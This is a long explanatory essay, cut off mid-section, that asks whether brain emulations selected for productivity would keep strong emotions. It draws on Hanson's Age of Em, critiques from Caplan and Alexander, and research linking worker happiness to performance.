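# Would emulated minds selected for productivity keep their emotions?

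## What are emulated minds, and how would they be selected for productivity?

An emulated mind is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Neuroscientists call the process whole brain emulation, while science fiction writers more often call it uploading. The economist Robin Hanson, who has studied the idea's social consequences for decades, calls an emulated mind an "em". An emulation's original is the person whose brain it models.

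Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. The idea interests economists mainly because software is easy to copy. If emulations competed for paid work, whoever controlled the copying (an employer, an investor or the emulation itself) would have reason to copy the best workers most, and before long most workers would be copies of a small number of unusually productive people. Some writers expect joy in work and other strong feelings to survive this selection, since such feelings seem to accompany the best human work. Others expect competition to leave only habits of action that take little computation.

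### From a brain to a running copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divide the job into scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice, most likely with an electron microscope. Slicing would destroy the brain. Most experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the paper thought the images would need to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Software would then trace every nerve cell from slice to slice, find the synapses where cells meet, and estimate from their appearance how each cell and synapse behaves. The result would be a very large database of parts and connections. To run the emulation, a computer would repeatedly apply the same local rules to calculate how each part changes in response to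 its neighbours. A simulated or robotic body would supply sights and sounds and carry out movements.

Emulation assumes that below some scale the finer detail stops mattering, so that a simple rule can replace, say, the chemistry inside a synapse. If no such scale exists, emulation fails. A map of the brain's connections is also not enough, because it doesn't show how strongly one cell drives another. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists recording living brain activity as a separate requirement.

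Their report also distinguishes simulation, which matches what a system does, from emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for emotion because the diary model could write an angry sentence without anything in it resembling the process that made the diarist angry, while an emulation would have to run that process.

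The builders of an emulated mind would not need to know how the mind works. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares emulation to "porting" a program, which means moving it to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom assume the same under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding", but they add that builders would need some grasp of the whole to know which data to collect and whether the result was right.

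This is why an emulation would start with its original's emotions. Someone copying a brain piece by piece, without knowing what the pieces do together, can't identify the emotional parts and leave them out. Emotion also depends on neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine that change how whole populations of nerve cells respond. Sandberg and Bostrom count more than 200 of them and think that an emulation probably has to include their interactions, because they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. A builder who left them out to get rid of moods would risk losing learning as well. Hanson expects that early models with faulty hormonal regulation of emotion would mostly go mad or try to kill themselves, which would make them unfit for work.

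A reader of the economics site Econlib objected in 2016 that people able to emulate a brain would know enough to keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a separate self-awareness part that could be removed while the rest kept working. The reader accepted this but could not imagine anyone achieving emulation without learning far more about every component, especially with an endless supply of copies to experiment on. Both points seem right, but for different periods. The first emulations would be of whole minds, including self-awareness, and how long that remained true would depend on how quickly researchers learned from experimenting on the copies.

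### How far the technology has come

Brain emulation is far behind artificial intelligence that doesn't copy a brain. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. The largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), covers the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, and was made with the Janelia research campus and others. For mice and humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report densely mapped samples of about one cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the human brain. They also found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and that models still mostly leave out neuromodulation, the part most obviously tied to mood. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds, and called it an upload. But Троицкий вариант — Наука's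 *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains that in the kind of brain model used for such demonstrations, only the wiring and the number of contacts are measured. The model's builders gave every neuron the same firing threshold because they could not measure each one. After a wave of similar demonstrations in September, the neuroscientist Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". A Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain plans to spend five years collecting data, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) considers emulations of insect-sized brains plausible within the decade and puts a human-scale effort, costing over 10 billion dollars, "about a decade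 or more" away.

That last fact conflicts with the order of events on which Hanson's scenario depends. In his 1994 essay, he supposed that artificial intelligence would be very hard, so people would learn to copy minds before they learned to design them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he still assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. In a talk on the book, he said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human ability they had seen covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10%, which at a steady pace put human-level AI two to four centuries away. AI has since progressed much faster. In 1994, Hanson thought that writing novels and doing mathematics were among the first trades emulations could enter, and AI systems already do both.

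So the argument about emotions applies only if emulations arrive before other machines take the work, or if some large class of work stays open to them for another reason. Where a cheaper machine does the job, nobody pays for copies of productive people, and the selection described below doesn't start.

### Copying and the fall in wages

If that condition holds, the economics follows in a few steps, which Hanson explains with the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her belongings, her spouse and her job, while the copy would start with nothing. If she neither wants nor objects to having others like her around, she might reasonably agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If wages are well above the minimum needed for that, she might agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its hardware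 and pay it back.

The copy can start work at once, without a childhood or law school, so the supply of lawyers can grow as fast as factories build computers and lenders provide the money. Each new copy lowers the wage a little, and copying stays worthwhile until the wage falls to the lowest that some capable lawyer will accept for her copies. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to go that low, a few willing ones could fill the market, as long as there were too many of them to form a cartel. In the end, there are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those working are copies of one woman.

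Speaking to Gizmodo, Hanson gave a formula for where the wage settles, which one can write as

$$w = h + \frac{T}{N} + c$$

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training an emulation for the job, *N* is the number of trained copies that share this cost, and *c* is the extra amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job. Copying changes the middle term most. If training costs a million dollars, it adds 100,000 dollars to what each copy must earn when ten copies share the cost, and one dollar when a million do. In a large market, this leaves *h* and *c*, and *c* is small once two good candidates want the work. A wage that just covers the hardware is a subsistence wage, like a human earning just enough to eat.

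Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of hardware and utility costs by the time 1000 people had been scanned and 1000 useful "tweaks" to their minds were available. In his account, virtual food and scenery would cost little, and an emulation on a subsistence wage need not be hungry, ill or in pain. But it would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, and short-lived copies that start in the morning and end or retire by evening would do much of the work.

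The workers would also be very similar. Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that most would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". In his book, most wages go to the 1000 most productive families of copies. If recruiters could scan anyone from a population of roughly eight billion, selecting a few hundred people would mean choosing about one in twenty or thirty million.

In the 1994 essay, this process favours capable people who will work for very little and who value life even when it is hard. Hanson expects investors to seek out such people because they are the most likely to repay a loan. Over many rounds of copying, he expects selection to favour whoever earns the best long-term return on resources, including those spent on rest and new skills, rather than whoever is poorest. Selection would remove only the "frills" that do not earn back the resources spent on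 them. The dispute over emotions is largely about whether strong feeling is one of these frills.

Hanson assumes throughout that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. A government, or more plausibly an agreement among many governments, could limit copying or set a minimum wage. Selection would then be weaker or would favour something other than productivity. He accepts that strong global coordination could impose such rules, but thinks it would require close surveillance and be hard to manage.

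### Three ways to select a mind

People who argue about what "selection" would do to emulations often mean different processes. It helps to distinguish three, because each gives the selector a different degree of control over the emulations' emotions.

The gentlest method is to choose whose brains to scan and which emulations to copy, without changing the minds themselves. The selector has to accept all of a person's traits together. If the best available programmer is also vain, easily bored and devoted to her sister, her million copies will be too. A feeling becomes more common under this process when people who have it work better or accept lower pay, and rarer when they do not, whether or not the feeling is the reason. An emotion with no use could therefore spread because a very good engineer happened to have it.

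Hanson and his critics disagree about whom selection would favour. Hanson reasons from the traits of productive people today, and expects emulations to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable and extraverted, more often married and religious than people now, and low in neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and other bad moods. That already implies a change in what the average worker feels, even if nobody alters any minds. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib in 2016, asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. The two descriptions overlap, since Hanson also expects workaholics, but they differ on how much of the rest of a human personality these workers would have. Even Caplan's candidates are human, though, and choosing whom to copy cannot produce a mind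 outside the range of people who have lived.

Employers could choose which moment of a mind to copy, as well as whose mind. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. An employer with a day's worth of these copies could start each morning's workers from one saved when the original was rested and in good spirits. The workers would be in a better mood than the original usually was, without any change to the mind itself.

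Adjustment goes further by making a small direct change to a working emulation, comparable to a drug or surgery, such as raising the level of one simulated neuromodulator or weakening one pathway. Hanson's 1000 tweaks are changes of this kind. Applied one at a time to 1000 originals, they give a million variants, and combining tweaks would give more. A selector could then try to reduce a programmer's worry while keeping her concentration, instead of accepting the mix of feelings she already has. Such trials would also be much easier with emulations than with people. Hanson pointed out, without recommending it, that experimenters could combine crude modification, "the equivalent of neuroactive drugs or even torture", with rerunning a mind from an identical starting point. A tester could change one copy, leave another alone, compare a week's work, then discard both. But a tester who does not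 understand the system learns only whether the change helped with the task tested, and might not notice the loss of a feeling that also served some rarer purpose.

Redesign means replacing or removing whole parts of an emulation until it no longer works as a human brain does. The selector can find another way to do the job an emotion was doing, or decide that the job no longer needs doing. Human nature sets no limit on the outcome. Hanson's scenario ends before this point. In 1994 he wrote that the era of uploads would end once people learned to modify minds substantially, or built artificial intelligence at a competitive cost, and that it was hard to predict what would follow either event. We can therefore infer little about redesigned minds from his predictions about who emulations would be.

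### Feelings, habits and a stubborn programmer

"Keeping emotions" is also ambiguous, since it can mean keeping felt emotions or keeping dispositions. A felt emotion is an experience that is pleasant or unpleasant and more or less intense. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, such as persistence or caution, whether or not any feeling goes with it. The two usually occur together in humans, so people seldom distinguish them in everyday speech.

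Suppose that a payment system fails about once in five thousand transactions and nobody knows why. Three emulated programmers work on the problem separately. Each spends eleven hours on it and runs about two hundred unsuccessful tests before finding the fault on the next one. The first keeps going because she loves this sort of puzzle, and she is absorbed and happy for most of the day. The second keeps going because she believes her employer will delete her if she fails. The third feels nothing, and when a test fails, she runs another. All three have the same disposition to persist, and the employer gets the same repaired system from each.

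That day's evidence gives no reason to select any of them over the others for productivity. Selection would favor one only if having or lacking the feeling changed something that affects profit, such as how many faults each finds in a year, how much hardware each needs, what wage each will accept, or how often each breaks down. Whether feelings do change such things is a factual question about minds, which neither side can settle by definition.

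The first two programmers also show why pleasantness and intensity need separate treatment. Both feel strongly, but an economy staffed by copies of the second would be a horrible place, even though it had kept strong emotions in full. Suppose a fourth programmer works the same eleven hours in a mood of mild contentment. Replacing the first programmer with the fourth would make the feeling much less intense but still pleasant. Selection could therefore preserve strong feelings without preserving happiness, or weaken feelings without causing misery.

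An emulated programmer could plausibly be made to work through fear. In his Econlib review, Caplan asked why the owners of emulations would not drive them with threats of pain, exhaustion or sudden death. Hanson had argued in his book that employers today hardly ever use pain on workers in advanced industrial jobs, which suggests that it does not motivate them well. Caplan replied that free workers would simply quit, so the rarity of pain in modern offices is little evidence of how well it works on people who cannot leave. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb. This weakens Hanson's inference, but it does not show that fear works as well as enjoyment, because we cannot tell from one successful project how the same people would have done without the threat. Hanson also expects little slavery because, when free emulations already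 work for about the cost of their hardware, an owner gains almost nothing by refusing to pay them. That argument concerns whether anyone would bother to own emulations, not how fear would affect their work.

The three ways of selecting would also produce different programmers. A recruiter choosing originals could find people much like the first, second and fourth programmers, but probably nobody quite like the third, because even a very placid person feels something over eleven hours. Someone making adjustments could copy the frightened programmer, reduce her fear a step at a time, and check whether she still runs the 201st test. Only redesign could dependably produce the third programmer, who feels nothing, and the designers would have to replace whatever function the feelings had served.

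An employer might not know whether an emulated worker had subjective experience. Sandberg and Bostrom list an emulation that can fill a social role, such as doing a normal human job, separately from one that has subjective experience, and say the relationship between the two is not obvious. A labour market directly tests only how well an emulation fills the role.

Some people deny that emulations would feel anything. Caplan wrote in another Econlib post that they "wouldn't really be conscious anyway" and would suffer no more than paper in a shredder. For those who agree with him, the question of whether emulations would keep their emotions is only about how they would be disposed to behave.

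## Why might selection for productivity keep strong emotions?

People who do exceptional work often seem to feel strongly about it. A mathematician close to a proof is too excited to sleep, and a surgeon stays angry with herself for weeks over a slip that her patient never noticed. If employers made a million copies of each, they would copy the excitement and the anger along with the skill. The case for expecting strong emotions to survive starts from this observation, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

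1. Strong feeling accompanies the best human work.
2. Employers make most emulations by copying the people who do that work.
3. The feeling helps to cause the work, or nobody can remove it without damaging the work.
4. Therefore, selection for productivity keeps strong feeling.

The first premise is only a correlation, which psychologists can measure. The third combines two claims, and one might stay true much longer than the other. If the surgeon's anger makes her more careful, an employer who removed it would lose money no matter how skilled his technicians were. If the anger isn't useful itself but is linked to something that is, it will last only until a technician learns to separate the two.

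The premises don't require the feeling to be pleasant, so terror would satisfy them too if it makes workers productive. Caplan thinks it motivates workers who can't quit, and in a second exchange with Hanson on Econlib he added that it would work better on emulations than it did on slaves. An owner who doesn't know what a worker can do may set the quota too high and punish people who did their best, but an owner with thousands of copies of one worker would know what to expect.

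### How Hanson expects emulations to feel

In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that emulations think and feel like humans, can be eager, ashamed or compassionate, and are almost all psychologically near the range of human variation. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, he lists "getting mad and falling in love and striving for status" among the human styles that emulations keep. Emulations would keep these emotions because they are accurate copies of human brains, regardless of how productive they are.

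Hanson also describes productive emulations as workaholics on the level of Olympic medallists and heads of state, and says "They love their jobs." In the book's chapter summaries, he counts the claim that "productive people are happier" in favour of the emulation economy. In a talk on the book, he called inferences of this kind, from productive people today to emulations, "weak predictions".

These passages don't establish the first premise, because they describe how pleasant feelings are, not how strong. A person can love her job calmly. When Hanson does discuss strength, he mostly expects emulations to be more composed, patient and peaceful than we are. Most of his emulations have lived for at least 50 subjective years, and he expects older ones to prefer peace to excitement. Employers also want steady output from trained workers. If a worker became depressed, or developed a feeling as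 strong as lovesickness, they might replace her with a copy saved before it began instead of trying to cure her.

Some details fit the premise better. Fitch, summarizing the book to Hanson, mentioned that workers are most productive under moderate stress, and that artistic industries might cultivate emulations with bipolar disorder and copy them just before a manic phase. Hanson also expects work teams pushed to their limits to swear, insult and tease one another, as people in high-stress jobs do now. The manic artist is the clearest case of an employer paying for intensity. But the employer is choosing when to copy the artist as well as which artist to copy, and might have no use for the same artist in an ordinary week.

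Long hours don't show that someone enjoys the work either. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had known quite a few workaholics, many of them engineers, and judged their lives to be usually at least half as worth living as average lives, and often far more. A commenter there thought the main question was whether workaholics enjoy their work or use it to cope. An employer who looked only at output would copy both kinds of workaholic.

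Hanson's scenario gives fairly good reason to think that emulations would like their work, but much less reason to think that they would feel strongly about it. His more general argument about human minds is more useful for the second claim.

### Repairing old parts instead of discarding them

Hanson made that argument in reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, feared that employers would drug and alter emulations until they could think only of the task in hand. Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander had "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design".

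He argues that our behaviours and the modules of our brains arose because they helped our ancestors compete in an earlier setting. An economy of emulations would reward somewhat different behaviour, so the most competitive minds would not be exactly like ours. But anyone who wants a more competitive mind already has a large set of parts that work together, so it makes more sense to repair those parts and find new uses for them than to throw most of them out and start again. He doesn't single out emotions in this argument, but they are among the parts.

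Rest breaks are his first example. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are, so even an emulation who loved her job would need them. Alexander quotes figures from the book that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute and rest restores it at about 1% per minute. An hour of work lowers performance by about 6%, which takes six minutes of rest to recover, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day.

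But copying gives employers a way around this. Hanson infers from the same figures that many tasks would last about an hour, and that an employer could make a short-lived copy for each. A copy that ends after an hour never takes its break. Alexander describes a surgeon who is copied after a good night's sleep. Each copy works until it tires and finishes its current operation, and then the hospital deletes it and starts another rested copy. The need for rest is still as deeply built into the surgeon's mind as Hanson thinks, but the hospital loses little working time to it.

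The same could happen to some feelings. Enthusiasm that keeps a researcher going through three years of failed experiments is of little use to a copy that exists for one hour. It would still matter in the emulation who trained for the job and is the source of the hourly copies. If the copies inherit it at no extra cost, nobody has a reason to remove it, and most workers would keep it even though most of them have no use for it.

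Hanson's second example, the wandering mind, would be harder for an employer to do without. Letting attention drift takes time from the current task but helps people find hidden problems and opportunities. Suppose that an emulated lawyer, while drafting a routine clause about delivery dates, starts thinking about a dispute from years ago and realises that another clause in the contract has the same flaw. An employer who measured clauses per hour would count the drifting as waste, but he couldn't have sent a separate copy to look for the flaw, since nobody knew there was anything to look for. Even if he kept ninety-nine copies focused, he would still need one whose mind wandered.

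The third example is office relationships. Hanson points out that workers who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and manage office politics, and that love and sex can be very helpful in forming and maintaining relationships. This seems to me the weakest of the three examples as an argument about productivity, because a worker can win at office politics without benefiting the firm. It may still work as an argument about selection. If managers decide whom to copy, and they like being liked, they will make more copies of charming people whether or not this benefits the firm. But this would select for charming behavior, which doesn't require a person to feel the warmth she shows.

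The book also gives less reason than the reply to expect love to survive. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson thinks it possible that adjustments could greatly reduce the desire for sex and romantic attachment "without reducing em productivity", and that many of the most productive emulations would accept them. Both statements could be true if love helps in some jobs and not in others, but then it would survive only in some jobs.

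Hanson's best illustration is Alexander himself, who held a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays on many subjects. Hanson doubts that Alexander would be substantially more productive on drugs that made him forget sex and focus on his immediate tasks, and thinks that an emulation economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is". Alexander's record is a persuasive reason to copy him, but it is weaker evidence that he needs every part of his personality to write the essays, because nobody has yet compared him with a version that lacks one, as emulations would make possible.

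### Does usefulness to our ancestors carry over?

*Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises the philosopher's point that even good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new circumstances. For example, a trait that helped hunters may be useless to a contract lawyer. One participant thought that people probably have inborn adaptations for enjoying some kinds of art and play, and that evolution may already be selecting against them but has not had time to remove them. He compared this with contraception, which people use happily even though it defeats the reproductive purpose for which sexual desire evolved.

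Hanson accepts more of this than his reply to Alexander suggests. In the *Introduction*, he calls our age a "dreamtime" of behaviour more maladaptive than ever before, because the world now changes faster than genes or even cultures can adapt. In his talk, he said that what felt natural to foragers was usually roughly the right thing to do, and that farming became possible only because culture could change people's norms and values.

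That history gives some support to each side. Farmers kept the feelings that had guided foragers well, even though those feelings guided farmers poorly. Farming societies got people to do new things through religion and pressure to conform, which presumably worked through old emotions such as shame and fear of exclusion. In this way they repaired and reused existing emotions on a huge scale. But they had no alternative, because nobody could alter a brain directly, so their example is little evidence of what competition would do with feelings that could be removed.

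Whether selection would remove strong emotions depends largely on how minds are built. An anonymous commenter on Caplan's original Econlib review observed that people who expect emulations to become mindless usually think of intelligence as a single algorithm. On that view, emotions and opinions exist only because evolution is a bad designer, and an engineer could remove them and keep the intelligence. If a mind is instead a large collection of parts that evolved to rely on one another, removing one damages others. Hanson takes this second view and thinks the complexity of the design makes emulations unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely. He expects some inclinations to weaken instead, such as those towards art or parenting. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, including those that support social interaction and those we share with most mammals. Fear and attachment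 to others seem to fit both descriptions.

Some strong emotions might survive among emulations because they are entrenched, even if they aren't useful. Another member of the reading group gave the example of the blind spot in the human eye, which persists because evolution seldom moves to a worse design on the way to a better one. An engineer who understood the whole design would not face that obstacle.

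### Could strong feeling be a by-product?

Even if top workers do feel strongly, their emotions may be a result of their success rather than a cause of it. A champion is happy partly because she has beaten everyone else. An emulation of her would remember winning, but she would live on a subsistence wage among thousands of colleagues exactly as good as she is. If her joy in work depended on being exceptional, it might fade, and we would then find out whether her work got worse.

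Selection might also spread feelings for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone works. Fitch asked Hanson what would happen if people wanted to be copied out of "moody dissatisfaction" or "narcissistic desperation". Nobody can sell copies of people who refuse to be copied, so willingness matters as much as talent, and any trait that goes with willingness would spread too. Narcissism might therefore become very common even if no employer wanted it. Hanson replied that he was comfortable working out what selection would favour, whether or not people like the result.

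In another post for Econlib (2016), Caplan argues that employers have reason to prefer docile workers, because profit depends on what it costs to keep workers in line as well as on what they produce. Slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" because an obedient slave saved them the expense of force. On this reasoning, a brilliant engineer who flies into a rage whenever someone changes her design could lose out to a slightly less brilliant one who doesn't mind. A reader of the post replied that this works for tasks such as picking cotton, where an overseer can see who is slacking, but that where the work takes creativity or the output is hard to measure, a well-treated free worker adds value that no overseer could have demanded. Both seem right about the kind of work they have in mind, so which argument applies better to emulations depends on which kind most of them would do.

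Hanson's answer casts doubt on the second premise. He told Fitch that schools and large organisations already reward conformity, that only a limited number of professions substantially reward creativity, and that he expects both to continue among emulations. The first companies to sell emulations would look for occupations with many customers, such as software engineering and law. When people say that great work comes from passion, they tend to be thinking of poems and scientific discoveries. The first premise could be true of poets without applying to most workers in an economy made up largely of emulations in jobs like law.

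### How much each way of selecting demands

If employers only choose originals, the third premise hardly matters, because they have to take the whole person. Nor does the correlation in the first premise need to be large. Suppose that productivity and strength of feeling both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of *r* between them. People who are *z* standard deviations above average in productivity will then on average be

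$$r \times z$$

standard deviations above average in strength of feeling. Choosing about 300 people from eight billion puts *z* near 5.4. With a weak correlation of 0.2, the typical person chosen would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and so would feel more strongly than roughly 86% of people. With a correlation of −0.2, the typical person chosen would be calmer than 86% of people. (Bell curves are unreliable so far from the average, and 0.2 is only an example, so these numbers are rough.)

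In the first case, about one in seven of those chosen, or around 40 people, would still feel less strongly than the average person while being as productive as the others. If they were also easier to manage, or accepted lower pay, employers could fill most jobs with copies of those 40. They roughly match the workers Caplan called "robot-like" in a short assessment for Econlib (2016), where he thought it "silly" to discuss their love lives. So a correlation between strong emotions and productivity can be enough to favor emotional originals, but it decides the outcome only if calm has no other advantage that employers would pay for.

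Adjustment is much more demanding, because employers can test feelings one at a time. A feeling that only accompanies talent is then at risk as soon as someone has a reason to remove it, and people would have good reasons to look for such feelings. In an example from a commenter on Overcoming Bias, a modified emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry, and its developers could charge 5% of the wages for the licence. Under this pressure, a strong feeling is safe only if it helps produce the work, or if every available way of weakening it does other damage.

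Hanson's assumptions make that second protection quite strong. In his talk, he treats an emulation as a black box. Its owner can copy it, erase it or run it at another speed, but can't edit it to combine, say, one person's music with another's memory of a Christmas holiday. But the small adjustments that his book allows may weaken the argument, since reducing a feeling takes much less understanding than moving a memory. Alexander says he can already suppress sexual desire with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil.

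Redesigning emulated minds could remove even useful feelings, and Hanson doesn't claim otherwise. He ends his reply to Alexander by saying that he is not "trying to offer any long term assurances" and that it is reasonable to worry about what we will lose. His confidence that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive extends only to the early part of the era. A commenter on his Overcoming Bias post about workaholics guessed that personality and consciousness might start to reduce efficiency within a few years of the first emulations, or sooner. That fits Hanson's timetable, in which the whole era lasts perhaps a year or two by human clocks. To most emulations, it would seem like several thousand years, because they would run far faster than a human brain.

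## Do the best workers feel more strongly about their work?

Most research finds that people who feel good at work do somewhat better work. It is harder to say whether better workers feel more *strongly*, because researchers usually ask how pleasant a feeling is and seldom how intense. Someone who clicks the happiest face on a staff survey could be elated or calmly content.

Many studies compare different people, such as a cheerful programmer and a gloomy one. A recruiter choosing whom to emulate needs only this comparison, because he copies the whole person. Other studies follow the same person from week to week, or change her mood on purpose. These are more useful to an employer deciding which saved copy of a worker to start from, or whether to adjust her.

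### Comparing happy workers with unhappy ones

Psychologists usually express the link between feeling and performance as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For job satisfaction and performance, two well-known estimates from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are 0.17 and 0.30. The larger estimate draws on 312 samples with a total of 54,417 workers and is corrected for errors in measuring both satisfaction and performance.

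A correlation of 0.30 means that satisfaction is associated with only about 9% of the variation in performance. If both follow bell curves, about 40% of the people who perform better than average are less satisfied than average. *Happy-Productive worker thesis* (Bayona, Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes research that sorts workers into four groups by their well-being and performance, only one of which is both happy and productive. A recruiter could find plenty of dissatisfied people who do excellent work.

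Job satisfaction is a judgement, though, and someone can judge her job to be good while being bored for most of the day. Felt emotion seems to have a slightly closer link with performance. *Cross-cultural Evidence of the Relationship between Subjective Well-being and Job Performance* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2022) pooled 78 samples with 18,853 people and found that performance correlated at 0.37 with how good people felt, and at 0.27 with how well they judged their lives to be going. *Happiness and productivity* (Fang, Veenhoven and Burger, 2025), which drew on 33 studies covering 27 countries and regions, also found a positive link. It varied between occupations and seemed strongest for how a worker feels most of the time. The paper called for more studies comparing feelings with judgements, and described evidence of a causal effect as "thin on the ground".

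Some of the correlation may come from how researchers measure performance. Many studies rely on supervisors' ratings, and Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) warn in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* that a supervisor may rate a worker highly because she is happy and agreeable, even if she gets no more done than anyone else. An employer who used such ratings to decide whom to copy would still select cheerful people but wouldn't gain much output. He could avoid this mistake by counting finished work instead.

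Absorption in a task is closer to what people mean when they say a great engineer loves her work. Psychologists who study "work engagement" divide it into vigour, dedication and absorption. *The Link between Work Engagement and Job Performance*, a 2023 meta-analysis, gives a correlation of 0.38 between absorption and performance from 29 samples, and 0.36 for each of the other two.

Flow is an extreme form of absorption, in which someone is so caught up in an activity that she loses track of time. Across 22 studies of sport and games, flow and performance had a correlation of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.38, though several of the studies found no link. The correlation doesn't show which causes the other, since players may become absorbed because they are winning.

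Flow may not be a strong emotion. People often say that they noticed no particular feeling during it, because all their attention was on the task, and that the enjoyment came afterwards. Flow also depends partly on the work. *Antecedents and outcomes of work-related flow*, a meta-analysis of 113 samples with 60,110 people, found that flow is associated with characteristics of the job as well as of the person. If a violin maker were scanned for her ability to become absorbed in her work, her copies might therefore be less absorbed when processing insurance claims.

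Research on passion for work comes nearer to measuring intensity. Much of it follows the psychologist Robert Vallerand in distinguishing harmonious passion, where people choose the activity freely and fit it in with the rest of their lives, from obsessive passion, where they feel they have to do it even when it damages everything else. Curran, Hill and colleagues (2015) reviewed 94 studies of the two kinds, covering 27 outcomes including performance, well-being and ill-being. Pollack, Ho and colleagues (2020) pooled 106 samples, totalling 38,481 people, in *Passion at work* and also included more specific passions, such as those for inventing things or founding companies. They found that passion relates to outcomes differently depending on how researchers define it, so a single correlation for "passion" would be misleading.

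Workaholism is relevant because Hanson expects emulations to be workaholics. Cheng and Gu (2022) pooled 45 samples and found that working excessively and working compulsively both correlate positively with performance. The correlation was mainly with contextual performance, which means useful work outside the job's main tasks, such as helping colleagues and volunteering. This fits a little awkwardly with the picture of emulated workaholics as super-productive specialists, since an employer who pays a lawyer for finished contracts may not value the extra help to colleagues.

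### What happens when someone's mood changes

A correlation across people can't show whether good feelings cause good work. Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, tested this by making randomly chosen people happier. They paid everyone for each correct answer to a set of long additions. In the main experiment, some people first watched a comedy clip while others watched a neutral one. In another, some people got chocolate, fruit and drinks. The happier groups were about 12% more productive. They finished more sums but didn't get a larger share of them right, which is consistent with trying harder rather than thinking better.

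A fourth part of the research covered people who had recently had a death or serious illness in the family. They were less happy and less productive, which fits the other results. But grief and illness could reduce someone's output in ways that have little to do with happiness.

An employer of emulations could get this gain cheaply by showing a worker a comedy once and starting each day's copies from a version of her saved while she was still amused. But the experiments covered only a short session of adding, so they don't show whether an amused person writes better software over several months.

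Bellet and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real job. They studied telephone sales staff at 11 call centres of BT, a British telecommunications company. Each Thursday for six months, they emailed the staff to ask how happy they had felt that week, and the staff answered by clicking one of five faces. The saddest face was the most common answer. The researchers then matched the answers of 1,157 workers with BT's sales records.

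Workers sold slightly more in weeks when they were happier. Each extra point of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 was associated with about 1.4% more sales. But this figure reflects more than the effect of happiness on sales. Selling a lot can cheer someone up, and a busy week can increase sales while making workers less happy. In an earlier version of the paper, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020) found that when a worker answered twice as many calls, her happiness fell by nearly 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Busy weeks would therefore hide some of the benefit of being happy.

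To separate mood from workload, they used the weather. Fog, rain and snow made workers less happy in buildings with a lot of glass, but made no clear difference in buildings without windows. Customers rang from all over the country and the company did not send calls to the nearest centre, so rain over one building should not have changed what its callers wanted to buy. A typical increase in visible bad weather (one standard deviation) lowered happiness by about 0.195 points and sales by about 2.6%. If the weather affected sales only through mood, one can divide the second number by the first to get the effect of a whole point of happiness:

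$$\frac{2.6\%}{0.195} \approx 13\%$$

Bellet and colleagues estimate that workers made about three more sales a week when they were happier, on a base of 25 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.0). The workers mainly turned more of their calls into sales, and did not stay longer or take fewer breaks.

The estimate is about nine times as large as the simple link between happiness and sales. Busy weeks and a crude happiness scale could explain some of that gap, but the gap is large, and the estimate's wide interval allows for a much smaller effect. The study is better evidence that good moods helped these workers than of how much they helped.

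*Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method and got the opposite result. It studied 2,720 workers in nine American call centres belonging to one retailer. When workers logged in to a staff website, they could choose one of five moods, from "frustrated" to "unstoppable". The researchers used rain, and the local sports team's result the day before, to find changes in mood that the work hadn't caused.

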